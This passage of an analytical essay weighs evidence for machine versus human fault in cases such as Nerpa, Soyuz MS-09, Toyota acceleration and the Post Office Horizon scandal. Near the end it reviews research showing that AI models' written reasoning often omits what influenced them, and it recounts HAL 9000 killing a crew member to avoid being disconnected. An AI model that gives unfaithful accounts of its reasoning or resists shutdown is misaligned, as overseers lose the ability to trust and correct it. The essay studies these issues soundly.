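By then, two juries had declined to convict the people whom investigators had blamed. Those verdicts don't establish that the control system released the gas by itself, because a jury must acquit if the prosecution hasn't proved its case and doesn't have to decide what happened instead. Proving a system fault would require its own evidence, such as a record of the commands that the control system received and sent. No such evidence appears to be public.

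The release of the gas also doesn't fully explain the deaths. If the reports about the solvent are right, whoever supplied or accepted the gas may have made the release more deadly. Whoever allowed so many people aboard may have made escape harder. Both would be true whether a sailor or a computer opened the valves. Focusing on the sailor would leave those causes in place, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, although the acquittals spared him the legal blame.

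The only indication of fear in the case is an allegation, the sailor's reported claim about pressure from investigators. The only documented distrust of the control system comes from people who told journalists they suspected it. There is no good public evidence that the crew relied on the system too much, and the number of deaths does not show that they did.

### The hole in Soyuz MS-09, 2018

On the night of 29 August 2018, ground staff noticed a slow drop in air pressure aboard the ISS. They let the crew sleep because the leak posed no immediate danger. The next day, the crew traced it to a hole about two millimetres wide in Soyuz MS-09, a Russian spacecraft docked to the station. They covered the hole with tape, then sealed it with epoxy.

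The first suspected cause was a micrometeoroid, a speck of rock moving fast enough to pierce the hull. That explanation lasted only a few days, because photographs taken from inside showed what looked like marks from a slipping drill. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that someone had apparently drilled the hole. He left open whether this had happened on Earth or in orbit.

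In September, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that investigators were considering whether American astronauts had made the hole to force an early return to Earth. The station's American commander flatly denied that the crew had been involved. Three years later, the Russian news agency TASS published an unnamed official's allegation against one American astronaut. NASA's leaders publicly defended her and said they did not find the accusation credible.

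There is stronger physical evidence that someone used a drill than there is about who used it. The spacecraft launched on 6 June and held its pressure for about 12 weeks. If a worker made the hole on Earth, something, possibly a botched sealant repair, must have plugged it through testing and launch and then given way. A hole made in orbit would not have needed a plug, but someone would have had to drill through the hull of an inhabited spacecraft without being caught.

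During a spacewalk in December 2018, two cosmonauts cut through the outer insulation to photograph the hole and collect samples. Later that month, the section with the hole burned up in the atmosphere, as that part of a Soyuz always does, so investigators had to work with the photographs and samples. In 2019, Rogozin said that Roscosmos knew what had happened but would not make it public. No one has publicly established who made the hole, where and when, or whether they did it deliberately.

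The public accusations show distrust between the partners. The claim that this distrust affected the technical investigation is only an inference, because the investigators' findings are not available to compare with the accusations. There is no evidence that fear made the crew misjudge the leak, or that they had relied too much on the pressure monitoring. The monitoring worked and gave them time to find the hole.

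### Comparing the five cases

| Case | First suspect | What the evidence supports | Was a machine wrongly accused or cleared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet, 2013 | The drink bag | A blocked water separator in the backpack | Wrongly cleared |
| Computers, 2007 | Power from the new American solar wing | Corrosion, probably caused by a faulty dehumidifier | Wrongly accused |
| Ammonia alarm, 2015 | A possible coolant leak | A false signal from a relay computer | Neither |
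| Nerpa, 2008 | A sailor | Unresolved in public; two juries acquitted him | Unknown |
| Soyuz MS-09, 2018 | A micrometeoroid | Someone drilled the hole; who and where are unknown | Neither, on present evidence |

Of the five cases, one had a wrongful accusation, one had a wrongful clearance, two had neither, and one can't be classified. If the Nerpa's control system released the gas by itself, investigators wrongly cleared a machine there too.

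Even this small count depends on which equipment is treated as the machine. The drink bag was equipment too, so it was also wrongly blamed in the helmet case. In the computer failure, people suspected the solar wing and overlooked the dehumidifier a short distance away. Blaming one piece of equipment often means clearing another, so a single mistaken diagnosis can count as both kinds of error.

Five selected cases can't show how often crews wrongly blame or clear a machine. These cases became well known because many people died, someone nearly died, or governments and space agencies argued in public. When a pump fails and the crew replace it the same afternoon, nobody writes a long report or holds a trial. The sample therefore leaves out most of the faults that people diagnosed correctly at the first attempt, and probably many mistaken diagnoses that did no harm. Estimating the rate would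 require a complete record of faults over a fixed period, with the first diagnosis written down before anyone knew the final one.

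## What would show that the machine failed

To show that a machine failed, someone has to establish that it departed from its specification, that the departure caused the event, and that rival causes explain the evidence less well. In the helmet case, ground staff cleared a faulty backpack because another explanation seemed good enough. In 2007, Russian officials suspected a sound solar wing because it was new.

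### What the claim requires

A specification states what a machine should do under given conditions. Suppose a controller's specification requires it to increase the airflow through the scrubber whenever carbon dioxide passes 2.5 mmHg. If the reading reached 2.8 and the controller sent no command, it departed from its specification. The crew's surprise wouldn't show such a departure, because they may have expected the wrong thing.

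The departure must also have made a difference. If the controller sent its command ten minutes late during a four-hour rise in carbon dioxide, it malfunctioned, but the level would have climbed almost as high without the delay.

Other possible causes matter even when a machine did malfunction, because something else may have caused the problem. For example, a cabin's controller could have a software error while its scrubber has a worn-out bed, and finding the error wouldn't show that the bed was fine.

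A machine can also meet a bad specification, as the hypothetical pressure controller did when it vented the cabin on schedule. In that case the design may have failed even though the controller did not. To support a claim that the design failed, an investigator has to compare the specification with what the crew needed and what the designers knew.

Courts make a similar distinction. Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* summarises a lawsuit over Toyota cars that had allegedly sped up by themselves. The judge dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect, which usually means that a product differs from its intended design, but let the claim of a design defect go to trial because a reasonable jury could find one from circumstantial evidence and expert testimony.

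A departure from specification is harder to identify in an AI system that learned its task from data, because nobody wrote down the correct output for every input. Its specification may be only a promised error rate. If the makers of a diagnostic aid promise that it will be wrong at most 5% of the time, one wrong diagnosis is not a departure. An aid with exactly that error rate would make at least one mistake in 20 diagnoses about 64% of the time, but four or more only about 1.6% of the time, so four mistakes in 20 would be good evidence that the aid is worse than promised. Even then, the crew would have to show that one of those mistakes led to the event.

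### A worked example

In an invented case, the carbon dioxide reading is high and the crew consider four causes. Based on past faults, they assign a probability of 5% to a controller fault, 30% to sensor drift, 45% to a worn scrubber, and 20% to a valve that a crew member left in the wrong position.

They first measure the air with a hand-held meter. If the carbon dioxide really is high, the meter will read high 95% of the time. If the fixed sensor has drifted and the air is fine, the meter will still read high 5% of the time. The meter reads high, so they update each cause's probability by multiplying it by the chance of a high reading if that cause were true, then dividing by the total for all four causes. For the controller this is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the total is 0.68, so its probability rises to 7.0%. The reading doesn't test the controller itself, whose probability rises only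 because sensor drift has been nearly ruled out.

The crew then look at a log of the controller's commands, and every command is correct. They would expect this 95% of the time if one of the other causes is to blame. If the controller is faulty, a separate recorder wired to the valves would show every command as correct just 10% of the time. The controller's own log might do so 60% of the time, because a controller with a software error can record the command it should have sent instead of the one it sent.

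| Cause | At the start | After the meter | After an independent log | After the controller's own log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fault | 5% | 7.0% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Sensor drift | 30% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Worn scrubber | 45% | 62.9% | 67.1% | 64.5% |
| Valve left wrong by the crew | 20% | 27.9% | 29.8% | 28.7% |

The last two columns are alternatives, since the crew have one log or the other. The independent log nearly rules out a controller failure, while the controller's own log barely changes anything.

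Suppose a crew distrusts the controller and starts with a 50% estimate that it is at fault, with the other three causes scaled down in proportion. The meter reading raises that estimate to 59%. The independent log then lowers it to 13%, but the controller's own log would lower it only to 47%. Even though this crew reasons correctly from the same evidence as the first crew, with the weaker log it still thinks the controller is about as likely as not to be at fault. A second independent test as strong as the independent log would lower the estimate from 13% to 1.6%. A distrustful crew can therefore correct a bad initial estimate if the ship was built with instruments that the suspect machine doesn't control.

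All of these figures are guesses, but two assumptions could cause larger errors than a wrong guess. The first is that the pieces of evidence are independent. If someone calibrated the hand-held meter and the fixed sensor with the same faulty gas sample, the meter would agree with a drifted sensor nearly every time, so its agreement would not be evidence that the sensor was accurate. The second is that the list of explanations is complete, but this one omits someone exercising near the sensor.

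The most likely explanation here is a worn scrubber. A scrubber is also a machine, so "the machine failed" could be true even if the automation the crew suspected had worked perfectly, and the crew should therefore name the part they are blaming.

### When a test finds nothing

Engineers write "no fault found" when they test a suspected part and it works normally. This is strong evidence against a constant fault but much weaker evidence against an intermittent one, because the part may have been working during the test.

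A clean test is weaker evidence that a part works if the fault is rare. Suppose a fault shows up at random, on average once in 200 hours of running, and engineers run the part for 24 hours. Their chance of seeing the fault is about 11%. If they thought beforehand that the part had a 50% chance of being faulty, a clean test should lower that only to 47%. They would need to run it for about 600 hours, or 25 days, to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. If the fault appears only when the part is hot or vibrating, they could run it on a cool, still bench for a year without seeing it.

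A test can also miss a fault that is there the whole time. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes an accelerator pedal in which a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected two sensor outputs. The team recreated this short circuit in a 2005 Toyota Camry. When it occurred during driving, the car stored a fault code and lit a warning lamp. But if someone disconnected the battery or cleared the codes, the code did not come back, although the short circuit remained. A mechanic who cleared the code and scanned the car again could therefore have found no code. Pressing the pedal quickly triggered a safe mode that limited the engine, but pressing it slowly gave a jumpy response and could open the throttle fully. Releasing the pedal closed the throttle in every case.

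An engineer who finds no fault should also report how long the test ran, under what conditions, and how likely it was to reveal the suspected fault. Without those details, "no fault found" is weak evidence that the part works.

### HAL's antenna unit

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, predicts that a unit controlling the antenna that links the crew to Earth will fail completely within 72 hours. An astronaut brings the unit inside, and tests find nothing wrong with it. HAL proposes putting it back and letting it fail to trace the cause. Mission control then reports that, according to an identical computer on Earth, HAL is mistaken. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

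HAL predicted that the unit would fail later, so the clean test doesn't refute the prediction. How much the test counts against it depends on whether a unit three days from failure would already show some sign of failing, which the film never establishes.

The disagreement with the computer on Earth is better evidence. If both machines had the same data, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, although the clean test gives the crew some reason to believe the result from Earth. Agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, since two computers of the same design can make the same mistake.

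HAL's proposal is a good test in principle because the prediction has a deadline. If the unit still works after 72 hours, the prediction was false. A single false prediction would be an ordinary error for most diagnostic aids, but HAL claims that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, so one would be enough to show a departure from that record.

HAL runs the ship, including the antenna, so it could make the unit fail or misreport its state. A failure on schedule would therefore be about as informative as the controller's own log in the example. The crew could instead leave the spare in the antenna, which would keep their link to Earth, and run the suspect unit on a bench with its own power supply and a meter that HAL can't reach. However, a bench doesn't reproduce the cold and the load outside, so a unit that survived there might still have failed in place.

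The two astronauts agree to reinstall the unit and to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working, but HAL lip-reads the conversation and kills one of them during the spacewalk, so they never get a result. The killing proves that HAL is dangerous, but it leaves open whether HAL's prediction that the unit would fail was a malfunction, an honest error or a lie. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, attributes HAL's behaviour to a conflict between reporting accurately and orders to conceal the mission's purpose. By that explanation, HAL is closer to a machine with a bad specification, and the people who wrote the orders share the fault.

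### Unintended acceleration in Toyota cars

From 2002, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Some Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. By 2010 Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for pedals that stuck or caught on floor mats, but those defects didn't explain every report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked NASA's engineers to look for an electronic cause.

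They examined more than 280,000 lines of software, bought six cars from people who had complained, and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. They identified two ways in which the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. Two separate faults in the pedal sensors could together produce the same signal as a driver pressing the pedal, or the main processor could malfunction without the monitoring system detecting it. They found no sign that either had happened. They also noted that complaints had not risen across all of Toyota's models when the electronic throttle was introduced, but had risen with publicity.

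NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". When the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced the findings in 2011, he dropped that caveat and treated the failure to find an electronic cause as proof that none existed: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019, reproducing the 2011 statement).

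In 2013 a jury in Oklahoma heard the case of Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger. Michael Barr, her side's software expert, had spent about 18 months with Toyota's code. In the slides he showed the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he argued that NASA had relied on wrong information. NASA's report says that critical variables were stored in several copies and that the memory could detect and correct errors. Barr said that the throttle command had no second copy and that the main processor's memory had no such correction. He also said that Toyota had told NASA the software used 41% of one memory area, when the worst case was 94%, and that NASA never received the monitoring chip's code.

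If Barr was right, NASA based part of its reassurance on information from Toyota, which made the suspected system, and that information should be treated with the same caution as the controller's own log. Barr was a paid expert for one side, but his claims about the code and chips are specific, and he said Toyota's expert had not rebutted his chapters on them.

Finding flaws in the software did not establish that they caused this crash. Barr theorized that corrupted memory had stopped one of the software's 24 tasks, which he called Task X. That task calculated how far to open the throttle and also contained the main fail-safes, so the throttle could stay open with nothing to close it. He judged this more likely than not, citing an eyewitness account of an alert driver using the brakes, a stopping distance that seemed too long for a closed throttle, and the absence of a trapped pedal or a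 mechanical fault. He admitted that he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased any trace of a software failure.

A critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) accepted much of this description of the software but disputed the inference that it caused the crash. If Task X has stopped, a check on the monitoring chip closes the throttle about a fifth of a second after the driver presses or releases the brake. Barr's explanation therefore required that check to fail as well. If the task had stopped after the driver took her foot off the accelerator, the throttle would normally have been at idle already. In one of the two tests Barr showed, cruise control was speeding the car up, and in the other the driver was pressing both pedals. By his own account, neither was true of the crash. The critique also points out that he presented no specific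 evidence that any memory had been corrupted that day. Its author discloses that several car makers have hired his company since he reviewed the trial.

The regulator, NHTSA, reached a similar view in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015). The petition asked for an investigation of the Toyota Corolla, whose software came from a different supplier, but NHTSA assessed Barr's theory anyway. It objected that he had identified no specific defect, had not reproduced the failure in real driving, and had defended the theory by saying there were too many combinations to test. There are indeed more than 16 million combinations of 24 tasks that can each stop or keep running. A theory can be true even if nobody can test every version of it, so that last objection alone isn't decisive.

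NHTSA's better argument is that it found no sign, in complaints or warranty records, of the effects the theory predicts. If Task X had been stopping on the road, some drivers should have complained that the accelerator did nothing or that the engine lost power when they braked, and some cars should have stored a particular fault code. Drivers typically reported a surge while parking that began as they pressed what they believed was the brake. These reports matched the pattern of people pressing the wrong pedal, which NHTSA had seen for nearly 40 years, including in cars with mechanical throttles.

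| What the claim requires | Evidence for a software failure in the Bookout crash | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A departure from the specification | Defects in the code; tests in which stopping a task disabled fail-safes | Nobody showed that a task stopped on the day |
| The departure produced the crash | Stopping distance; the account of braking | The braking check should have closed the throttle |
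| Rivals explain the evidence less well | No trapped pedal or mechanical fault found | Pressing the wrong pedal leaves no mark on the car |

The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that at least nine of the 12 jurors agreed, the minimum required, and that Toyota settled before they could add punitive damages. A civil jury only has to find a claim more likely than not, so the verdict isn't enough for an engineer to treat the cause as established. The evidence that the software was badly designed is much stronger than the evidence that it caused this crash.

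The Corolla petition also shows how a log can mislead. The owner's car had recorded the accelerator at idle, the brake on, and the engine speed doubling in less than two seconds. These readings were consistent with a surge under braking, but also with a quick press of the accelerator, because the recorder updated the brake signal at once and the accelerator and engine speed only about every half second. NHTSA confirmed by testing that such a press could fall between two samples. The agency decided between the two explanations by testing the brakes, which could stop the car within three feet at the speeds involved and hold it still at full throttle with less than 20 pounds of force on the pedal.

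### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the Toyota dispute, people accused the machine and had to prove their case, whereas the British Post Office used a computer's output to accuse people. Its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from local branches, and the subpostmasters who ran them faced charges of theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Better detection might explain some of the rise, but a jump that large after a change of software should have made someone suspect the software.

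Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. After its repeal, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Expert Witness Institute says a defendant can overturn the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and whoever relies on it then has to prove that it worked.

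Subpostmasters had no access to the error records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon, held. As evidence of a fault, they could usually offer only a shortfall they couldn't explain, and the prosecution treated that same shortfall as evidence of theft.

Another problem with the presumption is that a system can be right almost every time and still lead to many false accusations. In an invented example, 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances. It would be right 99.99% of the time and still produce 52 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts caused another 50, about half of the people accused would be innocent.

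In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office's attempt to stop subpostmasters from proving the system's faults cost more than £100 million. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed the rest of the affected convictions through an Act, without examining each one.

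That law cleared the people without establishing that Horizon caused every shortfall. It didn't need to establish that, because a court should acquit someone whenever the prosecution hasn't ruled out a software error. Blaming Horizon for a particular missing sum would require more evidence, such as a record of the bug occurring at that branch in that week.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sought evidence from January to April 2025 on whether to change it. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports that one option was to make prosecutors prove that software worked before a court accepts its output. The ministry warned that this could slow prosecutions, and that no rule of evidence would have made up for the Post Office's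 deliberate failure to disclose what it knew. Replies differed on the remedy. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, called the presumption increasingly unfit, while the former lawyer Stephen Mason wanted experts to write a code of practice for judges and lawyers and keep it up to date.

No change appears to have followed by October 2026, so the presumption still seems to apply. The government that issued the call left office in 2026. The dispute has also spread to Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that convictions linked to Capture were unsafe.

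The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records. That distinction would be hard to make in a sealed cabin. A stored valve position looks like a recording, and an AI's conclusion that a crew member left the valve open is clearly generated. A carbon dioxide reading is somewhere in between, because software converts and corrects the sensor's signal before anyone sees it.

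### What an AI's own account is worth

A crew can ask an AI assistant why it gave a wrong diagnosis, and it will answer fluently. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Either text is useful evidence only if a different cause of the error would have produced a different text.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. But at a rate of 25%, finding no mention of a suspected influence is weak evidence that it was absent. Someone who thought there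 was a 50% chance that the hint had mattered should lower that only to about 43% if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

An explanation given after the event can also be wrong when the answer is correct. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one.

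Other results are more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues too complicated to use without working through them. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model was using the clue. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues told models to solve problems while following rules about what they wrote, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 61.9% of the time in its final answers but only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. If models can't easily control their reasoning even when asked to, deliberate deception there should also be difficult, at least for now.

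These findings suggest treating what an AI writes about itself as a lead. If an assistant writes in its reasoning that it ignored the nitrogen flow, investigators can check whether it did, but they learn little from reasoning that doesn't mention the flow. An assistant's statement that it is working normally deserves less weight than the controller's log in the worked example, because a log at least records events as they happen.

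Investigators can also rerun the same version of the assistant on the same data, change one reading, and see whether the diagnosis changes, which they can't do with a person. If the assistant's stated reason for diagnosing a stuck valve is low flow, but it gives the same diagnosis when the flow reading is normal, its explanation is wrong or incomplete. Many models' answers vary at random, so investigators would have to repeat each run many times. They would also need the exact inputs and model version, which someone must have saved before the fault. NASA's engineers noted that Toyota's cars had no means of capturing the state of the software before an incident, which is one reason the argument about the Bookout crash can't be settled now.

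### Acting before there is proof

The earlier example, in which a crew switched away from a scrubber that was probably fine, assumed that the backup works perfectly. A real backup can also fail, particularly when it relies on tired people turning valves by hand, so the crew should isolate a suspect system only if the backup is safer.

Suppose that switching to manual air control takes 60 minutes and that the crew then have a 2% chance of making a serious mistake. Suppose also that either such a mistake or an undetected controller fault would be as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of work. On average, the crew lose the equivalent of 260 minutes by switching. If they leave a suspect controller in charge, they lose 10,000 minutes multiplied by the probability that it is faulty. They should therefore switch if that probability is above 2.6%.

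In the worked example, the crew with the independent log put the probability that the controller had failed at 0.8% and should leave it alone. The crew with only the controller's own log put it at 4.5% and should switch, even though writing "controller failed" would be wrong more than nine times in ten. The distrustful crew should switch with either log, but their probabilities, 13% with the independent log and 47% with the controller's own, are still too low to justify writing that the controller failed.

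Some precautions don't depend on the cause. NASA found in tests that a brake override, which closes the throttle whenever the driver brakes, protects broadly against electronic, software and mechanical failures. The U.S. Department of Transportation denied any electronic cause and, in the same announcement, said it was considering requiring brake overrides and data recorders. These positions were consistent because an override also helps a driver whose accelerator has caught on a floor mat.

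As with the scrubber, operators should log the switch as a precaution and record the test that would clear the controller. Otherwise, a temporary precaution can lead people to assume the controller failed just because nobody reconnected it.

Precautions against a person need more care than isolating a controller, because they can be unjust. A crew that suspects someone of leaving a valve half shut can have a second person check every valve after maintenance, whoever did the work. This protects the air from another mistake without requiring the crew to decide who was at fault.
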